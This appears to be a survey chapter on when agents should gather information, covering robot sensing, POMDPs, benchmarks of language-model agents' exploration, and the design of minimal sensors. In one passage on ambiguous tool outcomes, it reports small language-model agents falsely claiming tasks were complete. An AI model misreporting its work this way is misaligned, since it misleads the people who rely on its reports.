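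Waiting helps if information will arrive anyway. Kreidl's machine gives a free reading every period, though waiting for the next one costs 10 if the machine is broken. HeartSteps can count a user's unprompted bouts of activity without sending a survey. When Gao and colleagues removed the link between these counts and the user's commitment, the agent that never sent surveys did much worse.

### Objections to calculating the value of a look

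Calculating the value of information may take more computation than the information is worth. Keshvari and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about a million sequences of looks. The radar would exceed that limit with five looks, each in one of 16 directions. But a designer can often do the calculation once, before the agent runs. For example, if the robot may look once and looking reduces its utility by 1, the look is worthwhile whenever the probability that the door is closed is between about 0.34 and 0.74, so the robot only has to check whether its degree of belief falls in that range. The value of perfect information also gives a quick test, since a look at the door cannot be worthwhile if it reduces utility by more than 4.5.

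Valuing each look as if it were the last, a common shortcut, misses looks that are useful only in combination. After the reading "open", a second look at the door was worth nothing by itself. Suppose the robot can take a third look if the first two disagree. The second look disagrees with the first with probability 0.32, and the third is then worth 2.5, so the option of a third look adds 0.32 × 2.5 = 0.8. The robot takes 1.32 extra looks on average, which subtracts 1.32c from the plan's value, so the extra looks are worthwhile if c is below about 0.61.

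Keshvari and colleagues give the example of a magnetic field sensor whose long measurements are precise but ambiguous, like the minute hand of a clock without an hour hand. A short, coarse measurement shows which range the value is in, and long ones can then locate it within that range. An agent can account for such combinations by planning at least a few observations ahead. Planning only one ahead is safer when each observation adds less than the one before, and for some measures of information there are proofs that it then comes reasonably close to the best plan.

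The agent's model may also be wrong. If the robot believes that its sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, it will press after "closed" and leave the door alone after "open". If the sensor is actually right with probability q, the average cost of this policy is 10.5 − 10q, excluding the cost of looking. When q is below 0.55, this is more than the average cost of 5 without looking, so even a look that costs nothing does harm. A designer can work out how wrong the model would have to be to change the decision. A look that costs 1 is worthwhile if q is above 0.65, so if tests show that q is between 0.7 and 0.9, the robot should look whatever the exact value.

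An agent can also improve its model by measuring. Gao and colleagues prove that, in a class of problems with finitely many states, an agent that can measure needs only polynomially many trials to learn a good plan, whereas POMDPs in general can require exponentially many. But an agent with too little initial incentive to measure may rely on its model's predictions too soon. In one of the 2020 experiments, in which actions sometimes had the wrong effect, such an agent got lost and needed more steps and more measurements.

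If nobody can supply probabilities, the agent can still ask what it could find out within a budget. Jamroga and Tabatabaei present a logic for such questions in *Accumulative Knowledge Under Bounded Resources*. In one example, a medical assistant has to find out whether a patient's disease is dangerous, using one test that takes five hours and two that take two hours each. The logic distinguishes cases where some series of tests would settle the matter in time, though the assistant may not know which series, from cases where the assistant is guaranteed to find out. With five hours, this assistant is guaranteed to find out, whichever test it starts with.

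## How well do language-model agents decide when to look and when to act?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model choose its actions. The program sends the model a context, which is a text containing the task and everything that has happened so far. It carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the context and asks for the next action. Opening a file, searching the web and asking the user a question are sensing actions, while editing a file and sending an email are ordinary actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which studies when such agents should hold back, counts tool calls, questions to the user and refusals as the agent's possible actions. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) treats the process as a POMDP in which the agent acts on its history of observations.

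The context contains the evidence for a knowledge state but usually not the state itself. If a command times out, the context records the timeout but not which states of the world are still possible. The model has to work these out whenever it chooses an action, much as an agent with a knowledge-based program does at each test. It may not do so consistently, as *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, September 2026) pointed out. Two histories that justify the same belief distribution can lead a model to different actions because their wording differs. For example, Bayes' rule gives the same result for two independent readings of a door in either order, but the order changes the text that the model reads.

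### Looking too little

In *Look Before You Leap* (May 2026), Ye, Shi and colleagues let agents explore three text simulations (household chores, science experiments and crafting) for up to 100 steps before giving them any goal. For each simulation, the researchers listed facts that a good explorer should discover, such as where the important objects were. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with and without the explorer's summary.

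| Explorer | Listed facts found | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | −2.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 31% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | +8.6 |

The small models often stopped early or repeated themselves, and their summaries were slightly harmful on balance. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the five, found most of what it could have found, so weak exploration is not a general limit of language models.

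Rewarding a model only for completing tasks can make it worse at exploring. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, the share of facts it found fell from 29 to 19 per cent. They then mixed in one exploration run, rewarded for the facts it found, for every five task runs. The model's average success rate was 73.9 per cent after task-only training and 77.2 per cent after mixed training. When it explored before receiving the goal, its success rate was 73.5 per cent after task-only training and 79.5 per cent after mixed training. More than half of the gain from 73.9 to 79.5 per cent therefore came from mixed training, without a separate exploration phase.

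*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, January 2026) examines what agents know about an environment after doing tasks in it. The agents played text games in 30 environments and then answered 1,967 questions about rooms, objects and keys. Some questions were about hidden properties. For example, an agent could learn whether a box was locked only by trying to open it.

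| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly | Hidden-property questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69% | 50% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 54% | 28% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 59% | 44% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration is the main bottleneck, but their scoring makes this less certain. A question counts as unanswerable for an agent that never took the action that would have revealed the answer, so an agent that explored little could still get a perfect score if it knew what it had not checked. The low scores suggest that the models also forgot what they had seen or failed to recognise what they did not know (a failure of negative introspection). The scoring may also explain why Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but did best on the questions, since more of its questions were probably unanswerable.

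### Looking first, then committing

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five models in February on a grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, and it normally sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. It can spend energy to scan a wider area for one step or to measure nearby squares whose contents are hidden. Its view is sometimes wrong, and hazards spread as it plays. Each model played 50 games on each grid size.

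| Model | Won, 6 × 6 | Won, 8 × 8 | Won, 10 × 10 | Average steps in 10 × 10 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | none |

The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini sensed the most and won in the fewest steps, although it may have won mostly easier games. Qwen3-235B, which ran without its step-by-step reasoning mode, rarely sensed and used up its energy on squares with unknown effects.

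Sensing early is reasonable because the agent can use the information for longer. But in this game the information goes out of date, since the rules governing energy use and the reliability of actions can change every 25 steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not calculate the best strategy, so we can't tell from their results whether the models should have sensed more later.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (July 2026) gives a clearer case of early commitment. An agent chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a job to, and one of the two was better. In most runs, the language-model agents settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB, a standard method that favours options with little evidence so far, mostly chose the better one but kept trying the other.

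An agent that commits early can also succeed but take longer. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) had nine models walk to a known location through three unknown layouts. With five worked examples in its instructions, GPT-5 always arrived, taking 26, 44 and 32 steps on average, while the shortest routes took 26, 25 and 24. GPT-OSS-120B also always arrived, in 28, 46 and 40 steps. Sandfuchs and colleagues attribute the detours partly to a habit of heading straight for the goal. Some of the extra steps were also due to the lack of a full map, without which no agent could be sure of taking the shortest route.

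### Planning on what is seen or on guesses

An agent can also save calls to the model by guessing what it has not seen. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using a version of the game Coin Collector in which the agent knows which of nine rooms contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only with connections it has observed, so it moves to an unexplored room and then plans again. An aggressive agent guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin and replans when a move fails, much like FF-Replan. In some trials, the aggressive agent also received accurate statistics about the layouts, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of them.

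The second game, a version of the household simulation ALFWorld, has five rooms, and common sense helps in guessing where things are. The table gives averages for DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The Coin Collector averages also include Gemini-3-Flash. Each model attempted 100 problems with each method.

| Game and method | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
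| Coin Collector, conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Coin Collector, aggressive | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Coin Collector, aggressive with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| ALFWorld, conservative | 100% | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| ALFWorld, aggressive | 99% | 2.8 | 3.7 |

In Coin Collector, guessing saved many calls with the statistics but few without them. Both methods solved nearly everything because an agent that guesses wrong in these games can just try again. With Son and Baral's jamming door, one wrong guess could make the goal unreachable. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend guessing only if the agent has reliable background information and can easily recover from failure.

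They also had the models write a formal description of the game for a classical planner to solve. This revealed errors in how the models used what they had already seen. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes included a statistically likely connection even though it had already observed that there was none. DeepSeek-Flash, working conservatively, often failed to update its own location, which caused more than 95 per cent of its failures in Coin Collector. In ALFWorld, agents using formal descriptions solved only 63 to 75 per cent of the problems with DeepSeek-Flash and 26 to 30 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B. A formal description therefore helps only if it is accurate and kept up to date.

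### When the newest models should not look

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested several of the newest models in November on 60 short puzzles whose best strategies were calculated exactly. In each puzzle, the agent may read some records and then travel back in time to change something, usually just one thing. Under one rule, reading only gives the agent information, while under the other, whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading can block the change it needs to make.

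In one puzzle, a dance can take place only if a dragon head was loaded onto a van, which happened with probability 0.3. The agent can go back and load the head. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, then with probability 0.7 it will see the head still in the hall, in which case it can no longer load it. Looking at the photo therefore lowers the agent's probability of success from 1 to 0.3. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that looking leaves the available actions unchanged.

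The table covers the 30 puzzles with a harmful record of this kind. In the last column, a note under each record stated what would be blocked if the agent read that record.

| Model | Success if reading only informs | Reads the harmful record | Success if reading can block changes | Reads the harmful record despite notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 94% | 4% | 89% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 28% | 82% | 4% |
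| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 39% | 76% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 73% | 72% | 45% | 81% |
| Best strategy | 94% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

When reading did nothing except provide information, the four newer models matched the best strategy. In other puzzles, where the agent had to read a particular record to succeed, they read it in 89 to 100 per cent of runs, so looking too little was not their main problem. They also understood the rule. After seeing that a change was blocked, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it, and when Sonnet did, it nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail. But the models often failed to consider the consequences before looking.

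Harmful reading fell to 3 per cent for Haiku, 6 per cent for Luna and 1 per cent for Sonnet when every record carried a general reminder that reading it can make some changes impossible. A larger model may not need the reminder if someone asks it about the puzzle directly. Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 check the puzzles by working out the best first actions and what each record could block, and all 420 of its solutions matched the exact solver's. But Zhang did not test Opus as an agent.

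Reading was free in these puzzles, so they do not test whether the models stop looking when information costs more than it is worth. Zhang cites other work from 2026 in which language models paid for checks that could not change their decision, and agents often did not use the useful information they found.

### Keeping an explicit record

Liu and colleagues tried to improve agents' use of information with three memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the history instead of keeping all of it in the context. GLM-4.6 completed 61 per cent of its tasks with the full history but only 39 to 51 per cent with the memory systems. One system, A-MEM, slightly improved the quiz scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B, but both models completed fewer tasks with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the systems discard details the agent needs later.

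A record that expresses uncertainty can do better. *Agent-BRACE* (May 2026) trains two models together. One writes a list of claims about the world, each labeled with how likely it is, and the other uses this list instead of the full history to choose actions. With the small models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, this approach had the best average result of the methods compared on three text games, although the training used only one of the games.

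Chattopadhayay and Halder keep the belief record outside the language model. A separate program calculates the belief distribution by Bayes' rule and sends the model only the result. On two tasks, they report better results with this method than with six alternatives, including a belief record in ordinary language. One task is the standard tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors. However, the designer must supply every probability, and a POMDP solver could use those probabilities to choose the actions without a language model.

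Language models may be able to supply some of those probabilities. In a simulated coding task from October, *Bellman Language Models* (2026) had Claude estimate how likely each move's outcomes were. A solver using these estimates needed 29.9 minutes per task, the same as with the true probabilities. When Claude chose the moves itself, the task took 33.0 minutes, or 32.2 if it first reasoned about what each move would reveal. At least in this simulated world, which Claude also wrote, the extra time came from Claude's choice of moves rather than errors in its estimates.

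An explicit record matters most when a mistake is hard to undo. Suppose an agent asks a service to create an invoice and the request times out. The request may have succeeded, it may have failed, or it may still be on its way. If the agent checks and finds no invoice, the request could still arrive, so asking again could create two. The planner in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, from October, keeps an explicit knowledge state. It blocks an action if the action would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate invoice, in any of the possible states, however improbable. It reports success only if the task is safely complete in all of them.

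Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each attempted 29 such cases with and without the planner's advice on what to do next. The program blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. The models safely completed 30 of 58 attempts with the advice and 9 of 58 without it. The advice also reduced their false claims of completion from 218 to 76.

The agent may not need a planner to use such a record. In a separate test without language models, simple rules that used the same set of possible states completed 28 of 37 cases, as many as the planner. The rules took 0.14 seconds of computing in total, and the planner took 9.5. Nobody tested whether advice from these rules would have helped the language models as much. The models also had to answer in at most 96 tokens (short pieces of text), with a requested limit of 128 for reasoning. A larger model with more room to reason might need the advice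 less.

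## Which sensors does an agent need for its task?

When an agent decides whether an observation is worth making, it works with the sensors it already has. Its designer can choose those sensors, and usually wants the cheapest ones that let the agent do its task. Such sensors often need to report much less than the full state of the world.

### Reporting actions instead of states

Erdmann (1992), in *Towards Task-Level Planning*, considers a simple case in which a robot, represented by a point on a flat floor, has to move into a small disk. Fitting a peg into a hole is a task of the same kind. If the robot tries to move with velocity v, its actual velocity may differ from v by up to ε|v|.

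The designer can describe the robot's position by its distance and direction from the disk. The robot needs only the direction to choose its next move, so a beacon at the disk that reports this direction is enough. If the beacon is wrong by a few degrees, the robot goes slightly off course and soon corrects itself. A sensor that reports the robot's position is not enough if its error is larger than the disk. A robot close to the disk then cannot tell which side of the disk it is on, so no move is sure to bring it nearer.

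Erdmann's general method is to plan first and design the sensor afterwards. As developed in Erdmann (1995), *Understanding Action and Sensing by Designing Action-Based Sensors*, it goes from a plan to a sensor as follows:

1. Find a plan that reaches the goal, assuming that the agent always knows the state, though its actions may be inexact.
2. Define a progress measure, which gives each state a number that falls with every step of the plan and is 0 at the goal.
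3. For each action, find the states in which it is certain to lower this number.
4. Build a sensor that always reports at least one action that is certain to lower the number in the current state.

The robot's progress measure is its distance from the disk. Suppose it aims α degrees away from the disk's centre. In the worst case, it approaches at a speed of |v|(cos α − ε), which is positive if cos α is greater than ε. When ε is 0.25, α can be as large as 75 degrees. The positions from which a given direction makes progress therefore form a wide wedge with its tip at the disk. Erdmann calls this wedge a cone of progress.

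The robot can still reach its goal with a very crude sensor, but it may take longer. If the sensor reports only "go north", "go south", "go east" or "go west", the robot can always aim within 45 degrees of the right direction. It then approaches the goal at a speed of at least 0.46|v|, compared with at least 0.75|v| with a perfect beacon.

The ideal sensor may be hard to build. If a part has two pins that must go into two holes, its rotation matters too, and Erdmann found no simple device that measures exactly what the robot needs. A beacon at each hole gives an approximation that improves as the part approaches the holes. Such a sensor also suits only one task. If the disk moves, the beacon has to move with it, while a position sensor can stay as it is.

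### More than one minimal sensor

Erdmann built plans by working backwards from the goal, which gives the fastest route from every state. Bruce Donald, another roboticist, described the resulting sensors as "minimal", because they convey exactly the information the robot needs. *Every Action-Based Sensor* (McFassel and Shell, 2020) shows that other sensors can equally be called minimal.

Their example is a world of seven regions, one of which is the goal. Besides the fastest plan, they consider one that follows a Z-shaped route through all the regions. This plan also reaches the goal from every region, and its progress measure is the number of steps left on the route. If the robot can detect only how bright a region is and whether a certain landmark is in view, it cannot distinguish regions C and D. It therefore cannot follow the fastest plan, which needs different actions in these two regions,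 but it can follow the Z-shaped plan, which uses the same action in both. A designer who considered only the fastest plan would miss this option.

Some plans that always work have no progress measure. Suppose a robot picks at random between the Z-shaped route and its mirror image, an S-shaped route, and keeps to its choice. It is sure to reach the goal, but it visits region B before D on the Z-shaped route and D before B on the other. A progress measure would have to give B a higher number than D and also D a higher number than B. McFassel and Shell prove that a plan has a progress measure if and only if it contains no such conflict, which they call a crossover. Erdmann's method fails at step 2 for a plan with a crossover.

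Their algorithm, CLIP, combines the plan with a map of the world, so that crossovers appear as loops. It then tries every way of removing actions that breaks the loops and still leaves a route to the goal. Each resulting plan has a progress measure and so gives one or more sensors. McFassel and Shell prove that, for problems with a single goal in which the robot may start anywhere, CLIP finds every action-based sensor obtainable from the original plan.

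### All the sensors that would be enough

Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors*, search for plans and sensors together, including sensors that nobody has built. In their example, a wheeled robot needs to reach a charging station without falling down any stairs. It knows only that it starts in one of three positions. Any of these four designs is enough, each with its own plan:

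| Sensor | What the robot learns |
|---|---|
| Camera that distinguishes red, grey and white places | where it is, when it passes a coloured place |
| Distance sensor | after two moves forward, whether it started in position 2 |
| Short-range laser scanner | after three moves forward, whether it started in position 3 |
| None | nothing, so it needs many steps and must be able to bump into walls safely |

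With the distance sensor, the robot never finds out whether it started in position 1 or 3. It does not need to, because the same moves lead to a charging station from either position.

Zhang and Shell list the circumstances the robot might observe and represent each sensor reading by the set of circumstances that could produce it. A sensor is then a collection of sets that together include every circumstance. If two sets overlap, the sensor is noisy, because the same circumstance can produce different readings. For example, the distance sensor may read "medium" when the wall is far away.

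The program starts from the robot's initial knowledge state and branches on every action and every set of circumstances a reading might represent. It then works backwards from the knowledge states in which the robot is certain to be at the goal, and keeps the collections of readings that lead there on every branch. If a sensor is good enough, so is any sensor that has only some of its readings but still covers every circumstance, because the robot has fewer cases to handle. The program therefore needs to store only the largest collections, which saves a lot of space.

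Zhang and Shell tested this on a smaller version of the charging problem, with two starting positions and 11 circumstances. A reading could stand for any of 2,047 sets of circumstances, and the program returned 767 of them. Any selection from these 767 sets that covers all 11 circumstances describes a sensor that is good enough. One selection corresponds to satellite positioning and another to a contact sensor, but many match no known device.

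A designer can exclude some of these by adding constraints, such as requiring each reading to stand for neighbouring circumstances. In another example, a robot on a circular track uses a timer to measure its angle from a beacon. There are 235,807 possible sensors of this kind if the timer is noisy and 2,183 if it is exact. So far, the method works only on small problems because the number of possible sensors grows quickly.

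### Choosing observations on a budget

Zhang and Shell look for sensors that guarantee success, without asking how long the robot takes. Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024), in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, take cost into account. Their optimal observability problem starts with a model of the agent's actions, a budget B and a cost limit τ:

Can a designer give each non-goal state one of at most B observations, so that the agent's lowest expected cost is at most τ?

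The agent cannot tell apart states that give the same observation, but it always recognises the goal. Each choice of observations therefore produces a different POMDP, a model of acting with imperfect observations.

Suppose a robot starts at random in one of the eight empty cells of this grid, where each number is the distance to the goal:

```
4   3   2
3   2   1
2   1   goal
```

A robot that always knows its cell needs 18/8 = 2.25 steps on average. Knowing the cell would take a sensor in every cell, but two sensors achieve the same average if they are in the two cells above the goal. The robot moves down if it detects a sensor and right if it does not, so it follows a shortest route from every cell. Sensors in the two cells to the left of the goal work equally well. With any other pair, some cell where the robot should move down looks the same as one where it should move right, so the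 average is higher.

The second example has five cells in a row, with the goal in the middle. The robot starts in one of the other four, chosen at random. Each move succeeds with probability 1/2, and otherwise the robot stays where it is.

| What the robot can observe | Can it remember? | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| its exact cell | not needed | 3 |
| which side of the goal it is on | not needed | 3 |
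| its distance from the goal | yes | about 4.7 |
| its distance from the goal | no | 10 |

Konsta and colleagues give 4 steps for a robot that knows its cell, but that is the figure for an end cell, not the average. The side and the distance each take two values, so both sensors use the same budget, but sensing the side is as good as full observation, while sensing the distance is poor. As with Erdmann's beacon, the robot needs the direction of the goal, not its distance. If it observes only the distance and has no memory, its best strategy is to move left or right at random.

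No algorithm can solve every optimal observability problem. Konsta and colleagues prove this by starting from a POMDP and labelling each action with one of its observations. An action has infinite cost if its label doesn't match the POMDP's observation for the current state, so the designer has to choose the same observations as in the original POMDP, apart from their names. An algorithm that could decide whether a good choice exists could therefore also decide whether the original POMDP has a good enough strategy, which is undecidable.

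The problem is NP-complete if the agent has no memory and always responds to an observation with the same action. A proposed solution is then a list of the observation for each state and the action for each observation, and a program can calculate its expected cost in polynomial time. If the agent may choose actions at random, the problem is still decidable in polynomial space.

An agent without memory needs at most one distinct observation for each action that the best strategy uses, because its sensor can report the best action in each state, as Erdmann proposed. The robot in the grid needs only two observations because it can always take a shortest route using only "right" and "down".

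*Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to solve much larger problems. Its program groups states that have the same set of best actions, then tries only combinations of whole groups. In the 3 × 3 grid, "right" and "down" are equally good in four cells, only "down" is best in two, and only "right" is best in the other two. There are only three ways to combine these three groups into two, compared with 256 ways to give each of the eight cells one of two observations.

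The table shows results for lines with two observations and the goal in the middle, where the agent has no memory and doesn't choose at random.

| Method | Longest line solved | Time for 377 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Konsta and colleagues, 2024 | 377 cells | 19 s |
| Better encoding, 2026 | 10,001 cells | 0.04 s |
| Grouping by best actions, 2026 | 200,001 cells | 0.005 s |

Across all their tests, Zvizdenco and colleagues report improvements of three orders of magnitude in size and five in speed. The 2024 times come from the earlier paper, so a faster computer may account for a small part of the improvement. The gains are largest when the budget allows the agent to do as well as it would with full observation. With one observation fewer, they report solving problems that include a 7 × 7 grid, far smaller than the grid of about 160,000 cells they solved with a sufficient budget. Grouping can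 also miss the only solution in such cases, because two states with the same best action may need different observations.

When only a few sensors are available, it is hard to guess where they should go. Zvizdenco and colleagues consider a line of seven cells with the goal in the middle, reliable moves and sensors that each identify one cell. Three sensors covering one side of the goal let the robot reach it in 2 steps on average, the best possible. If only two are available and the robot has no memory, the best places are the two cells nearest the goal on one side, which give an average of about 3.2 steps. If the robot detects no sensor, it is probably on the other side of the goal. With one sensor at each end of the line, the average is 7.3 steps, because the robot learns nothing in the four cells between the ends and the goal.

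### What can take the place of a sensor

In the five-cell line, memory more than halves the number of steps for a robot that observes only its distance from the goal. If the robot is next to the goal, moves right and finds that it is two cells away, it knows that the goal is to its left. Because it has no sensor for direction, it has to remember the first distance and its own move to work this out.

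A plan with a crossover also requires memory. In the seven-region world, a robot that has picked one of the two routes at random must remember which one, because the routes require different actions in the same region. In McFassel and Shell (2021), *Reactivity and statefulness*, a contextual sensor takes the robot's history into account when it reports an action. The designer of the seven-region robot could avoid memory by choosing a single route. But if a robot's observations are too limited, every plan that works may need memory.

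Computation can make up for a poor sensor too. Near the disk, a robot with a noisy position sensor can stand still and use a Kalman filter to combine repeated readings until its remaining uncertainty fits within one cone of progress, though this takes time. A better sensor makes planning easier. Erdmann notes that finite-horizon planning, which is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs that list every state, takes only polynomial time if sensing is perfect, even when actions are unreliable.

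A robot with better actuators, the parts that move it, needs less information from its sensors. In the disk task, more accurate steering widens the cones of progress. A sensor that reports one of three well-spaced directions is enough when ε is 0.25, but it must be able to report at least seven when ε is 0.9. A change to the mechanism can sometimes replace sensing. To put a pencil in a sharpener, a robot could watch the pencil, feel for the hole or stab at random until the pencil goes in. An engineer could instead build a linkage that guides the pencil into the hole from many starting positions. Draper Labs built a device that assembles tight-fitting parts without precise sensing or control.

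In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and other papers, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot should sense the world often and react to it directly instead of relying on memory and planning. A robot's model of the world can be incomplete or out of date, and building one requires interpreting sensor data. Brooks and Maja Matarić warned in 1993 that these data "are not direct descriptions of the world" (quoted in McFassel and Shell). For example, a program has to infer walls from distance readings and may get them wrong. Agre (1988) made a similar case about people, arguing that everyday activity is mostly improvised and that treating it as the execution of plans had led to impractical designs.

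A robot with an action-based sensor is reactive in Brooks's sense, because it does what the sensor reports. But the designer needed a model and a plan beforehand to work out what the sensor should report. A purely reactive robot also fails if the same reading requires different actions at different times. In the five-cell line, a robot that observes only its distance from the goal, and always reacts to the same distance in the same way, never reaches the goal from one side.

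A model can also reduce the work of sensing. The textbook section *Acting with Reasoning* recommends combining sensor readings with the agent's own predictions. If a robot can predict roughly where a landmark will appear in its camera image, its vision program has to search only that part of the image.

Some designs fall between reacting and planning. *Action Selection, Control State and Reactive, Behavior-Based AI* (1996) describes adding a memory of current decisions to a robot controller made up of simple behaviours. The memory makes the robot's behaviour more coherent but less reactive. Perception is part of each behaviour, and not all the behaviours are active at once.
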